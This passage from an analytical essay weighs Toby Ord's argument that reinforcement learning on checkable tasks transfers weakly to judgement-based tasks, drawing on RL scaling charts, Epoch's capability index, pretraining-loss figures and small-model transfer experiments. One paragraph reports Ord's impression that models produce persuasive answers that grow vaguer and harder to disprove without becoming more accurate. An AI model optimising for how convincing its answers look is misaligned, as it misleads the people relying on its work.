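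Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Developers might raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a solution worked, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He acknowledges that the whole argument may be much weaker than it first appears.

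RL that supplies only a few bits of information can still transfer widely if those bits select among habits that a model already has, such as double-checking each line. The bit count suggests that RL is a poor way to teach thousands of separate facts, but RL could still teach a handful of very general lessons.

### Depth without breadth

Ord's best guess is that RL has worked so well, despite being so inefficient, because it teaches a narrow task in great depth. He points to the game-playing systems of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind had hoped that its system for Atari video games would use what it learned from one game to play others, but training on one game usually got in the way of learning the next. It also built a system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

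Pretraining, by contrast, produced broad gains. For every subject that developers had in mind, the training text covered thousands that they didn't, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction. A model that did better on a test of one subject had usually improved at others too, and users kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't known about. In the Oxford AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord hypothesises that such surprises will become rarer as developers rely more on RL, because models will be as good as ever at what they practise but those gains will spread less to other tasks.

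He adds that the big successes of RL, in mathematics competitions and software engineering, came on the topics that companies had chosen for extra training. That fits his hypothesis, but it would also be true if transfer were strong, because companies would announce their results on those topics first.

The comparison with games is suggestive, but not very close. DeepMind's Atari system had no general knowledge to build on, whereas a language model starts RL after training on a large part of the internet and might apply a trick from geometry to a scheduling problem. Amodei's analogy with GPT-2 suggests another difference, which is that DeepMind trained on one game at a time, while developers now train a single model on many kinds of task. Controlled experiments on language models are a better guide to transfer than either analogy.

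Ord's 2025 hypothesis also differs from his June posts in that it was about whether developers train on an area, not whether a program can check a task. The hypothesis supports his later claim to the extent that developers leave non-verifiable tasks out of RL, but reward models let them include some of these tasks.

### Why 100 becomes 10,000

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares two ways of using more computing power on a reasoning model. One is to do more RL during training. The other is to use more computing power for inference (running the finished model) by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

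When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts showing how the model's score on AIME problems rose with the computing power used for inference and for RL. Roughly 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while roughly 100 times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%.

The charts have a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power by ten. Inference gained 60 points over two steps (a hundredfold increase), or 30 per step, while RL gained about 16 per step. RL's line has roughly half the slope, so RL needs twice as many steps for the same gain, which means 10,000 times the computing power instead of 100. Because halving the slope squares the increase required, ten times more RL is worth only about three times more inference.

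Ord checked this rule against every suitable chart he could find.

| Models and what varied | Benchmark | What Ord read from the chart |
|---|---|---|
| o1, RL training | AIME | 33% to 66% for 100× |
| o1, inference | AIME | 20% to 80% for 100× |
| o1 and o3, RL training | Another version of the AIME | 26% to 88% for 10,000× |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, inference | Another version of the AIME | About the same slope as o1's inference |
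| OpenAI's reasoning models, inference | ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles | Roughly that slope again |
| o3 against GPT-5, inference | SWE-bench (software bugs) and GPQA Diamond (science questions) | GPT-5 needed about a third of the tokens |

The figure of 10,000 is a rule of thumb. At o1's rate of 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL, a 60-point gain would need about 4,300 times more RL, while the chart that includes o3 implies about 7,400. A small error in reading a slope produces a large error in the multiple. GPT-5 fits the rule if it had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord had no figure from OpenAI and inferred that increase from the pattern, which weakens the comparison.

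Ord argues that the poor exchange rate hardly mattered at first, because developers were doing so little RL. If spending on RL grows tenfold from 1% of the cost of pretraining, the total training bill rises by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by (1 + 10) / 2, or 5.5. A chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that RL for its Grok 4 model already cost as much as pretraining.

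He then estimated how much RL alone would have to grow to produce a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump used about 100 times more pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that inference has to grow about 1,000 times to match that, and RL would have to grow by the square of that, or a million times. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, Ord calculated that this would require replacing every chip with five data centres as large as the original one and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected another jump or two in reasoning while RL still took little compute, and after that mostly gains from longer thinking.

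All the benchmarks in these charts have answer keys or tests, so they can show how much developers must pay for progress on verifiable tasks, but not how much of that progress transfers to other tasks. The essay could even be evidence against a widening gap. If RL becomes too expensive to scale up, verifiable tasks lose their main advantage, and progress on them may slow first. Progress on non-verifiable tasks would slow too, because there would be fewer gains to transfer from verifiable ones, but the essay gives no reason to think it would slow more.

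Ord also compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model from which Anthropic had probably built it. RL gave a noticeable boost when both models wrote reasoning of the same length, but most of the gain came from the newer model's ability to make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. Much of what RL teaches may therefore be how to think for longer without losing track of the problem. Ord's guess depends a good deal on whether this skill transfers to planning a research programme as well as it does to solving an equation, which is still an open question.

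### Replies to the scaling essays

Most of the published replies concern the cost of RL. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agrees with Ord that RL improves performance largely through longer reasoning. But it recommends taking the figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt" because, it says, Ord read his slopes off a few points on a chart without numbers on the computing axis. The November 2025 version of Ord's essay partly answers this by reproducing a copy of the chart with relative numbers on that axis, which makes it possible to confirm the hundredfold range. The RL curves still cover only two models from one company on one kind of mathematics problem. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a planning page from a group that organises public reviews of research, noted in April that nobody had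 independently audited Ord's chain of inferences.

Epoch also argues that RL methods have improved since o1 and o3. It cites a study in which a newer recipe, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope would remove the whole disadvantage Ord found, because it would bring 10,000 back down to 100. However, the study used far less computing power than OpenAI did, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company's method compares with GRPO.

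The Unjournal lists other results that bear on the plateau. With ScaleRL, performance follows an S-curve whose upper limit moves when researchers change the training recipe. BroRL, a method that increases the number of attempts, appears to get past points where RL had stopped improving. These results weaken the case that a plateau under one training method will last, but they don't show that a better recipe also raises the limit for tasks that no program can score.

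Epoch's remark about broader training is more relevant to the June dispute. Epoch thinks that much of the recent progress in RL came from better and more varied tasks, and that developers have put much of their effort into areas beyond mathematics and code. If variety produces generalisation, as Amodei believes, then Ord's examples from Atari and Go describe a stage that developers are leaving behind. But more variety within RLVR would still leave out the non-verifiable tasks that Ord has in mind.

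Epoch's other main objection is that computing is getting cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens, at around a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the price of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. On this evidence, longer thinking will not stay expensive, although Epoch warns that the smaller models behind some of these savings tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

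Epoch notes in a footnote that models are also getting exponentially better at problems they have to solve without writing out any reasoning, and that RL does not seem to be the cause. This counts against the fourth step of Ord's argument, because it suggests that something other than RL is still producing rapid gains. The problems are checkable, but if the gains come from larger or better pretrained models, there is less reason to expect them to be limited to checkable work.

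Ben West, a reader on the EA Forum, put to Ord OpenAI's own defence that companies can afford to continue because the revenue computing brings in is rising exponentially along with its cost. Ord doubted that the computing was causing the revenue. He pointed out that in the best-known scaling laws, a developer has to double its computing power about 20 times to halve a model's prediction error, so it would be very surprising if tripling computing power reliably tripled sales. He thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the computing.

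When readers asked about the future in the thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord conceded that new methods might keep arriving as old ones ran out, so that progress would continue as a series of stacked S-curves. He expected computing power to become perhaps half as important as a driver of AI progress, and he saw room for two more tenfold increases in RL. So he predicted only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. Anthropic said in June that it had not yet seen the curve bend, which is mildly surprising on this view but does not refute it.

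### What Ord has said since June

In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord divided non-verifiable tasks in a way that his earlier posts did not. He was asked about an essay by Tom Reed, who argues that AI could not reach superintelligence by improving itself inside a data centre. Reed's reason is that most skills require practice in the outside world. Ord answered that a system might become extremely intelligent there and still lack those skills. He compared it to a brilliant new graduate who could be the best applicant for an entry-level job at any newspaper but has never had to handle the angry response to a controversial story.

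According to Wiblin's summary, Ord thinks such a system might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but even together they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. Ord's more recent view therefore seems to be that AI will eventually acquire skills whose results arrive slowly, but will acquire them late. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI will level off lower on those skills.

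Ord sounds more doubtful about AI's ability to choose goals. He was impressed when an AI system disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, and he credited it with connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody knew were related. But he said that mathematicians also have to decide which of infinitely many true statements are worth proving, and that it was not clear AI could do this. He also said that AI systems could not create new mathematical theories such as information theory, which Claude Shannon founded.

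Ord applies the same distinction to AI research but is openly unsure what drives progress there. It may come mainly from what he calls hill climbing, in which researchers make small changes to existing designs and keep whatever raises the score. That work is verifiable, and current models may be able to do it, in which case capabilities could grow explosively. Progress may instead depend on rare ideas, such as the original proposal to build AI from networks of simple connected units, and Ord has not yet seen models produce ideas of that kind. Even if he is right about the plateau, it might not slow AI research much, because research might need less of the missing ability than he suspects.

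Ord also says that today's models produce answers the user will find convincing, and he compares them to a persuasive essay. He expects at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation, along with others that a non-specialist wouldn't notice. He suspects that as models get better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to prove wrong without necessarily getting more accurate. This is his impression from using the models, not a measurement. If he is right, people's ratings of AI's work on non-verifiable tasks could keep rising after the work had stopped getting better.

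## What "the same curve" can mean, and whether a lower plateau would show

Neither Anthropic nor Ord said exactly what it means for two abilities to follow the same curve. The phrase could mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

| What "the same curve" could mean | Does Anthropic's case against a stall need it? | Does Ord accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every ability is rising | Yes | Broadly, yes |
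| Every ability is rising at the same rate | No | No; he thinks tasks without a check improve "notably less" |
| One ability repeats another's path after a delay | Yes, for research judgement | Not in June, but partly in July |
| One underlying factor drives every score | No, though it would help a great deal | Not if tasks without a check have a curve of their own |
| Every ability levels off at the same height | Only in a weaker form | No, but this is his guess |

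Anthropic's wording suggests that abilities rise together, but its argument depends more on the idea of a delay. If AI systems lack research taste only "for a time", as Anthropic suggested, it doesn't matter much that they lack it today. Their taste would also have to become good enough to direct research, but it wouldn't have to level off at the same height as their other abilities. An AI system could be worse at choosing problems than at proving theorems and still choose them better than any person.

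The measurements in Anthropic's essay are good evidence that the abilities it tracks are rising. It is much harder to tell whether those abilities are rising at the same rate, because the measurements use different units. Claude's result on the training-code test is a multiple of the original speed, while its success on open-ended tasks is a percentage of sessions, so we can't say which rose faster without a common scale.

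Even the curve for a single measure can change shape when the scale changes. METR's charts of time horizons, for example, give every tenfold increase the same height. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A chart that gives both steps the same height can show a burst of progress that came partly from how the tasks were spaced.

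One way round the problem of units is to compare each measure with its own past. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line best fitted progress on that index. Epoch suggests that recent RL may not have focused on this kind of work.

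That result counts against the idea that everything improves at the same rate, but it gives Ord only partial support. A program can score WeirdML, so the lag can't be due to the lack of an automatic check. The lag better fits Ord's older hypothesis that abilities fall behind when developers don't train on them.

A delay can easily look like a permanent gap. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same RL speed-up arriving later. Someone who compared the two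 companies in mid-2025 might have concluded that Anthropic was permanently on a slower path.

If judgement lags behind programming in the same way, Ord's gap will close. But Anthropic could adopt the kind of training that had worked for OpenAI. Developers can't simply apply RLVR to a task that has no checker, so judgement would have to catch up in some other way.

### Why early data can't settle the plateau

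A simple formula for growth that levels off is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is the score and t is time. L is the ceiling, which the score approaches but never reaches. The constant k sets how fast the curve climbs, and t₀ is the time when the score is half of L.

Suppose two abilities both have k = 1. One has a ceiling of 95 and reaches half of it at t₀ = 0. The other has a ceiling of 60 and reaches half of it slightly earlier, at t₀ = −0.46.

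| Time | Score with a ceiling of 95 | Score with a ceiling of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| −2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| −1 | 25.5 | 22.1 |
| 0 | 47.5 | 36.8 |
| 1 | 69.5 | 48.7 |

At t = −2 the scores differ by less than a point, although one ability will end up far above the other. Real tests are too noisy to detect a gap that small. On Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step, the difference between two models had a standard error of about six points. With that much noise, the two curves would be hard to tell apart until about t = 0, when the lower one has passed its halfway point.

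The algebra explains why they start out so close. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately

y ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

The ceiling L and the halfway time t₀ appear only in the product L e^(−kt₀), so early data can determine that product but not L and t₀ separately. The product is 95 × 1 = 95 for the higher curve and 60 × e^0.46, or about 95, for the lower one.

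For the same reason, early data can't distinguish a delay from a lower plateau. Suppose judgement scores about 63% as high as programming at every early measurement. Judgement could be heading for the same ceiling of 95 but running 0.46 units of time behind, which would support Anthropic's position. It could also be improving without any delay towards a ceiling of 60, which would support Ord's.

Anthropic's remark that it has "not yet seen that curve bend" is therefore weaker than it sounds. A logistic curve gets steeper until it reaches half its ceiling. In the example, both abilities are still speeding up at t = −1, so an observer could truthfully report that neither had bent, even though one would never get past 60. If the curve is logistic, the absence of a bend does imply that the score will at least double before it levels off. That is useful in the short term, but it doesn't tell us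 whether the final level will be above or below that of a good researcher.

Some of the flattening that people may see in the next few years will come from the limits of the tests. A success rate that rose by 50 points in six months can't do so again from 76%, because at that pace it would reach 100% in about three months. Anthropic's chart of next-step choices has a "practical ceiling", which the company set by having a model write an ideal answer after seeing the whole session. Scores have to flatten as they approach such limits, even if the underlying ability is still improving. A flattening chart would not prove Ord right unless the test still had plenty of harder problems.

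Nobody, including Ord, could read a ceiling of 60 off the early part of the curve, and he didn't claim to. He expects a lower plateau because of how developers train models, and "guess" is a fair word for that expectation. The ceiling is also fixed in the formula, but a new training method might raise it, so even a clear bend would only show that the current method was nearing its limit.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

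Comparing different abilities requires putting them on one scale. The best-known public attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculated from 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. *When AI builds itself* doesn't rely on the index, but it is the most natural place to look for a single curve.

Individual benchmarks are useful only for a while, because they can't distinguish between weak models that all score zero or strong models that all score 99%. The ECI links benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams.

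Three quantities go into the calculation: the capability C of each model, the difficulty D of each benchmark, and the slope α of each benchmark. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is another logistic curve, but with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

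In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best accounts for the scores. Its Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval for each model's capability. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

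The ECI has no maximum, so it avoids the problem that percentage scores can't rise above 100. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best available score has risen in a straight line at about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning. On whether progress on benchmarks in general has slowed, the ECI supports Anthropic.

But the index can't settle the dispute with Ord, mainly because of the benchmarks it uses. These usually have an answer key or a set of tests, so the ECI mostly measures tasks where Ord already accepts that progress is rapid. For a sound statistical reason, Epoch AI also requires every benchmark score to lie between 0 and 1. This rule excludes some tests that depend on human taste, such as WebDev Arena, in which people vote for the better of two web pages and models receive a chess-style rating.

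Adding a few tests of judgement wouldn't be enough, because the formula has no term for a ceiling. As C grows, the expected score on every benchmark approaches 100%. If Epoch added a test of research judgement on which models were going to level off at 60%, the calculation couldn't represent that plateau. It would probably give the test a shallow slope, and the published curve would show slow progress towards a perfect score. Some of the mismatch might also be treated as noise, which Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark.

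An analyst could still find the problem by checking whether the most capable models kept scoring below their predicted results on that test, but this would require quite a few models beyond the point where the scores flattened. Until then, the test would have little influence on the index, because a benchmark with a shallow slope is less useful for telling which of two models is more capable. The ECI can therefore rise even if one ability has already stopped improving.

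### Is there one underlying factor?

The ECI works because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. A model that does well on graduate-level science questions usually does well on programming too. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, which also summarises performance on many kinds of task in one number. The correlation between scores is the best evidence for the idea that a single factor drives them all, and it gives Anthropic some reason to expect judgement to improve along with other capabilities.

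However, a single number can summarise the scores well even if they don't have a single cause. Between the ages of two and sixteen, children's height and vocabulary rise together, so a statistician who pooled all the ages would find a strong common factor. Height then stops increasing while vocabulary continues to grow. The same problem arises when comparing generations of AI models, because newer models usually have better data, more computing power and more RL. Almost any two abilities will therefore be correlated across generations, whether or not improving one would improve the other.

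The benchmarks also show signs of more than one factor. Epoch has described scores as general capability plus "Claudiness", its nickname for a second pattern that sets Claude models apart. It also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which can differ from the general one. In one of Epoch's illustrations, a model scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general index.

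Anthropic's own version of the ECI and Epoch's public version have shown different trends in recent progress. According to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while progress on difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If a single factor fully determined every score, the choice of benchmarks would matter much less.

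None of these differences is between verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, since vision, mathematics and programming all have benchmarks with answer keys. To test Ord's claim with a factor analysis, an analyst would need scores from many models on two large sets of tasks, one judged blind by people and the other scored by programs. The analyst would then have to check whether the human-judged scores stopped rising with the program-scored ones at the top of the range. The ECI doesn't contain the data for this.

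### Loss and benchmark scores come apart

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published another general measure, which doesn't need an answer key. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and Σ means adding up over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. Another name for this quantity is log-perplexity.

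OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November and argued that AI developers should use such figures to set shared safety limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though they were nearly three years apart. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Even so, GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and he concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

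Loss then began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR on 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then from February at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and METR considers anything from about four to ten times plausible, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Neither the ECI nor METR's own index of capabilities shows a matching break in its trend.

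Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and explaining why he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, but notes that it doesn't depend on RL at all. A limit on loss would therefore miss whatever a model gained from RL. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures behind his argument:

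| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company can be compared by loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives the same index scores for the four OpenAI models. Epoch's public index also puts o1 and o3 at similar levels, about 143 and 147.

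From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower on the index. As Kaplan points out, a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Loss and the ECI both look like measures of general ability, but in 2024 and 2025 the ECI rose sharply while loss barely changed, and in 2026 loss fell sharply without a matching jump in the ECI. A model's performance therefore seems to depend on at least two factors that can improve separately, rather than on one that drives every score.

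In the 5 December note that Techkoll reports, METR researchers suggest that the second might be how well a model uses the extra tokens it writes when reasoning. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let it write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Their suggestion is only a hypothesis, but it fits Ord's argument that much of what RL teaches is how to think for longer. It also fits OpenAI's finding, which 机器之心 says Kaplan accepts, that models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls.

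The earlier figures support Ord's view that RL produced much of the recent progress on benchmarks, but they don't show whether that progress transferred to tasks without a check. The index hardly measures research judgement, so it would have risen by about the same amount whether RL had improved that judgement greatly or not at all.

The 2026 figures are less favorable to Ord. His case for a lower plateau depends partly on progress in pretraining slowing down, which he still believed was happening in July, but OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining was by then improving faster than it had for years. Because pretraining doesn't need a checker, it could raise performance on the very tasks that RLVR can't reach if it keeps improving at this pace.

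Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Anthropic's figures make an artefact somewhat less likely. According to Techkoll's account of METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. 机器之心 puts the loss at 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November.

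A more serious problem with extrapolating from the drop is that it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, much of the drop is catching up, and the pace should slow again once the backlog is gone. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. The flat stretch before 2026 in OpenAI's data fits it well.

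A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better judgement. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, where a model does well by predicting what an engineer wrote next. That may require understanding the program well, but not judging whether it was worth writing.

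## Experiments on transfer from verifiable to non-verifiable tasks

When a company trains a leading model, it changes the data, the computing power and the rewards at once, so outsiders can't tell which change improved which ability. With small models whose weights are public, researchers can train several copies of the same model and change one of these at a time. Several groups have done this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) since 2025. Their results bear directly on Ord's claim that progress on verifiable tasks brings notably smaller gains on other tasks.

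### One model with different prompts and rewards

The closest test of that claim is from May 2026. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had been pretrained but not yet trained as a chatbot. They used the same RL algorithm for every copy, with 15 passes through 5,000 prompts, and varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward.

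The researchers trained some copies on competition mathematics and others on questions from many subjects, mostly scientific. Both sets included correct answers, which a checker used to score the replies. They trained other copies on chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. These requests have no correct answer, so a reward model scored the whole reply. The researchers also tried the reward model instead of the checker on the mathematics and multi-subject questions.

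Four of their tests show the pattern. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a programming test. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test conversation. In both, another AI model compares each reply with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, since judges tend to favour long replies.

| Practice prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
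|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

In mathematics and programming, the chat-trained copy did about as well as the others, although only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training with a checker worked slightly better on the hardest problems, with a score of 14.3% on the AIME competition against 11.7% for chat training.

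Conversation scores varied much more. RLVR on mathematics raised the Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, while chat training with a reward model raised it by 52.9, so training on mathematics produced 71% of the gain from direct training. On AlpacaEval it produced 45%. Anthropic could fairly cite this as a great deal of transfer from a reward that ignored whether replies were helpful, but the gains were still notably smaller than those from direct training, as Ord said.

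The experiment shows something like Ord's lower plateau. The copy trained by RLVR on mathematics scored 27.2, 29.7 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval after 5, 10 and 15 passes through the prompts, so it had almost stopped improving. The chat-trained copy scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 after the same numbers of passes. Training on far more verifiable questions doesn't seem to help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained on 46 times as many multi-subject questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on mathematics. The evidence for a firm ceiling is not quite complete, because the copy trained on 5,000 multi-subject questions with a checker was still gaining about four points every five passes when training ended.

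The training method caused this plateau, and the model could get past it. When Yin and colleagues took the copy trained on mathematics and gave it chat training with the reward model, its Arena-Hard score rose to 80.3 and its MATH500 score to 83.2. The model needed both a reward for good replies and practice on requests where the quality of the reply could vary. Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard when the model trained on mathematics prompts, but 7.8 points when it trained on the multi-subject prompts, where one answer can be better than another in more ways.

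These results hold up fairly well in the setting tested. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored all three copies it compared lower but still ranked the chat-trained one first, although that copy's lead on Arena-Hard shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. The lead also remained after a correction for length and formatting. The reward model used in training and the AI judge used in testing may still both favor qualities that people don't, which would exaggerate the benefit of the training.

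Applying this experiment's results to the dispute between Ord and Anthropic is a bigger step. The models were small, and each training run took only about three hours on eight processors. They were tested on single replies, without extended reasoning or long projects. Conversation is non-verifiable, but a judge can read a whole reply and assess it immediately, which is seldom possible with research judgement.

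### How much of the gain was learning to finish an answer

A model that has only been pretrained has some faults that almost any further training would fix. On Arena-Hard, the original Qwen model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of its replies, often enough to lose many comparisons through rambling alone. After RLVR on mathematics, that fell to 3.2%. Part of the apparent transfer could therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers.

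A rough calculation suggests that this explains some of the gain but not most of it. If every reply that hit the limit lost, the original model won about 26.5 / 0.744 = 35.6% of its other comparisons. If RLVR had only reduced the rambling, the score would have been about 0.968 × 35.6 = 34.5%, a gain of 8 points. The actual gain was nearly 38 points. The original model may have had other faults of presentation, so the improvement in the quality of its answers remains uncertain.

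Yin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a larger Qwen model and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to follow instructions. The last two columns below show the conversation gain from RLVR on mathematics divided by the gain from chat training with a reward model.

| Starting model | MATH500 points gained from RLVR | Share of the Arena-Hard gain | Share of the AlpacaEval gain |
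|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.2 | 71% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.0 | 59% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.2 | 6% | 17% |

The Llama model showed almost no transfer to conversation. Its Arena-Hard score went from 26.0 to 27.2 after RLVR on mathematics, and fell to 25.0 after RLVR on the multi-subject questions. The obvious explanation is that the model could already answer requests, so RLVR had fewer easy faults to fix. Because RL often follows a round of imitation, the Llama result may be a better guide than the Qwen results to what more RLVR does for a finished product. But the comparison is not clean, because Llama is a different family of model and RLVR didn't improve its mathematics much either, so there was less to transfer.

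A study from Princeton has a similar complication. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, concluded that the reasoning models learn through RLVR does not generalise well to open-ended requests such as planning meals or outlining an essay. Most of the mathematics models they tested had learned at least partly by imitating a stronger model's solutions, which makes them poor evidence about RLVR. One exception, Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, makes a more useful comparison:

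| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| After RL on chat with a reward model | 54.0 | 54.0 |

RLVR produced about three-fifths of the gain on AlpacaEval and nearly all of the gain on creative writing. Different groups trained the two models with different recipes, so these shares are less reliable than those from Yin and colleagues. They still suggest much more transfer than Bhaskar and colleagues concluded, at least for a model that starts with pretraining alone.

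### Tasks further from mathematics

Conversation differs from mathematics in subject and style, and it has no answer key. Two 2025 studies help separate these differences because they tested transfer to tasks that are unlike mathematics but still have correct answers.

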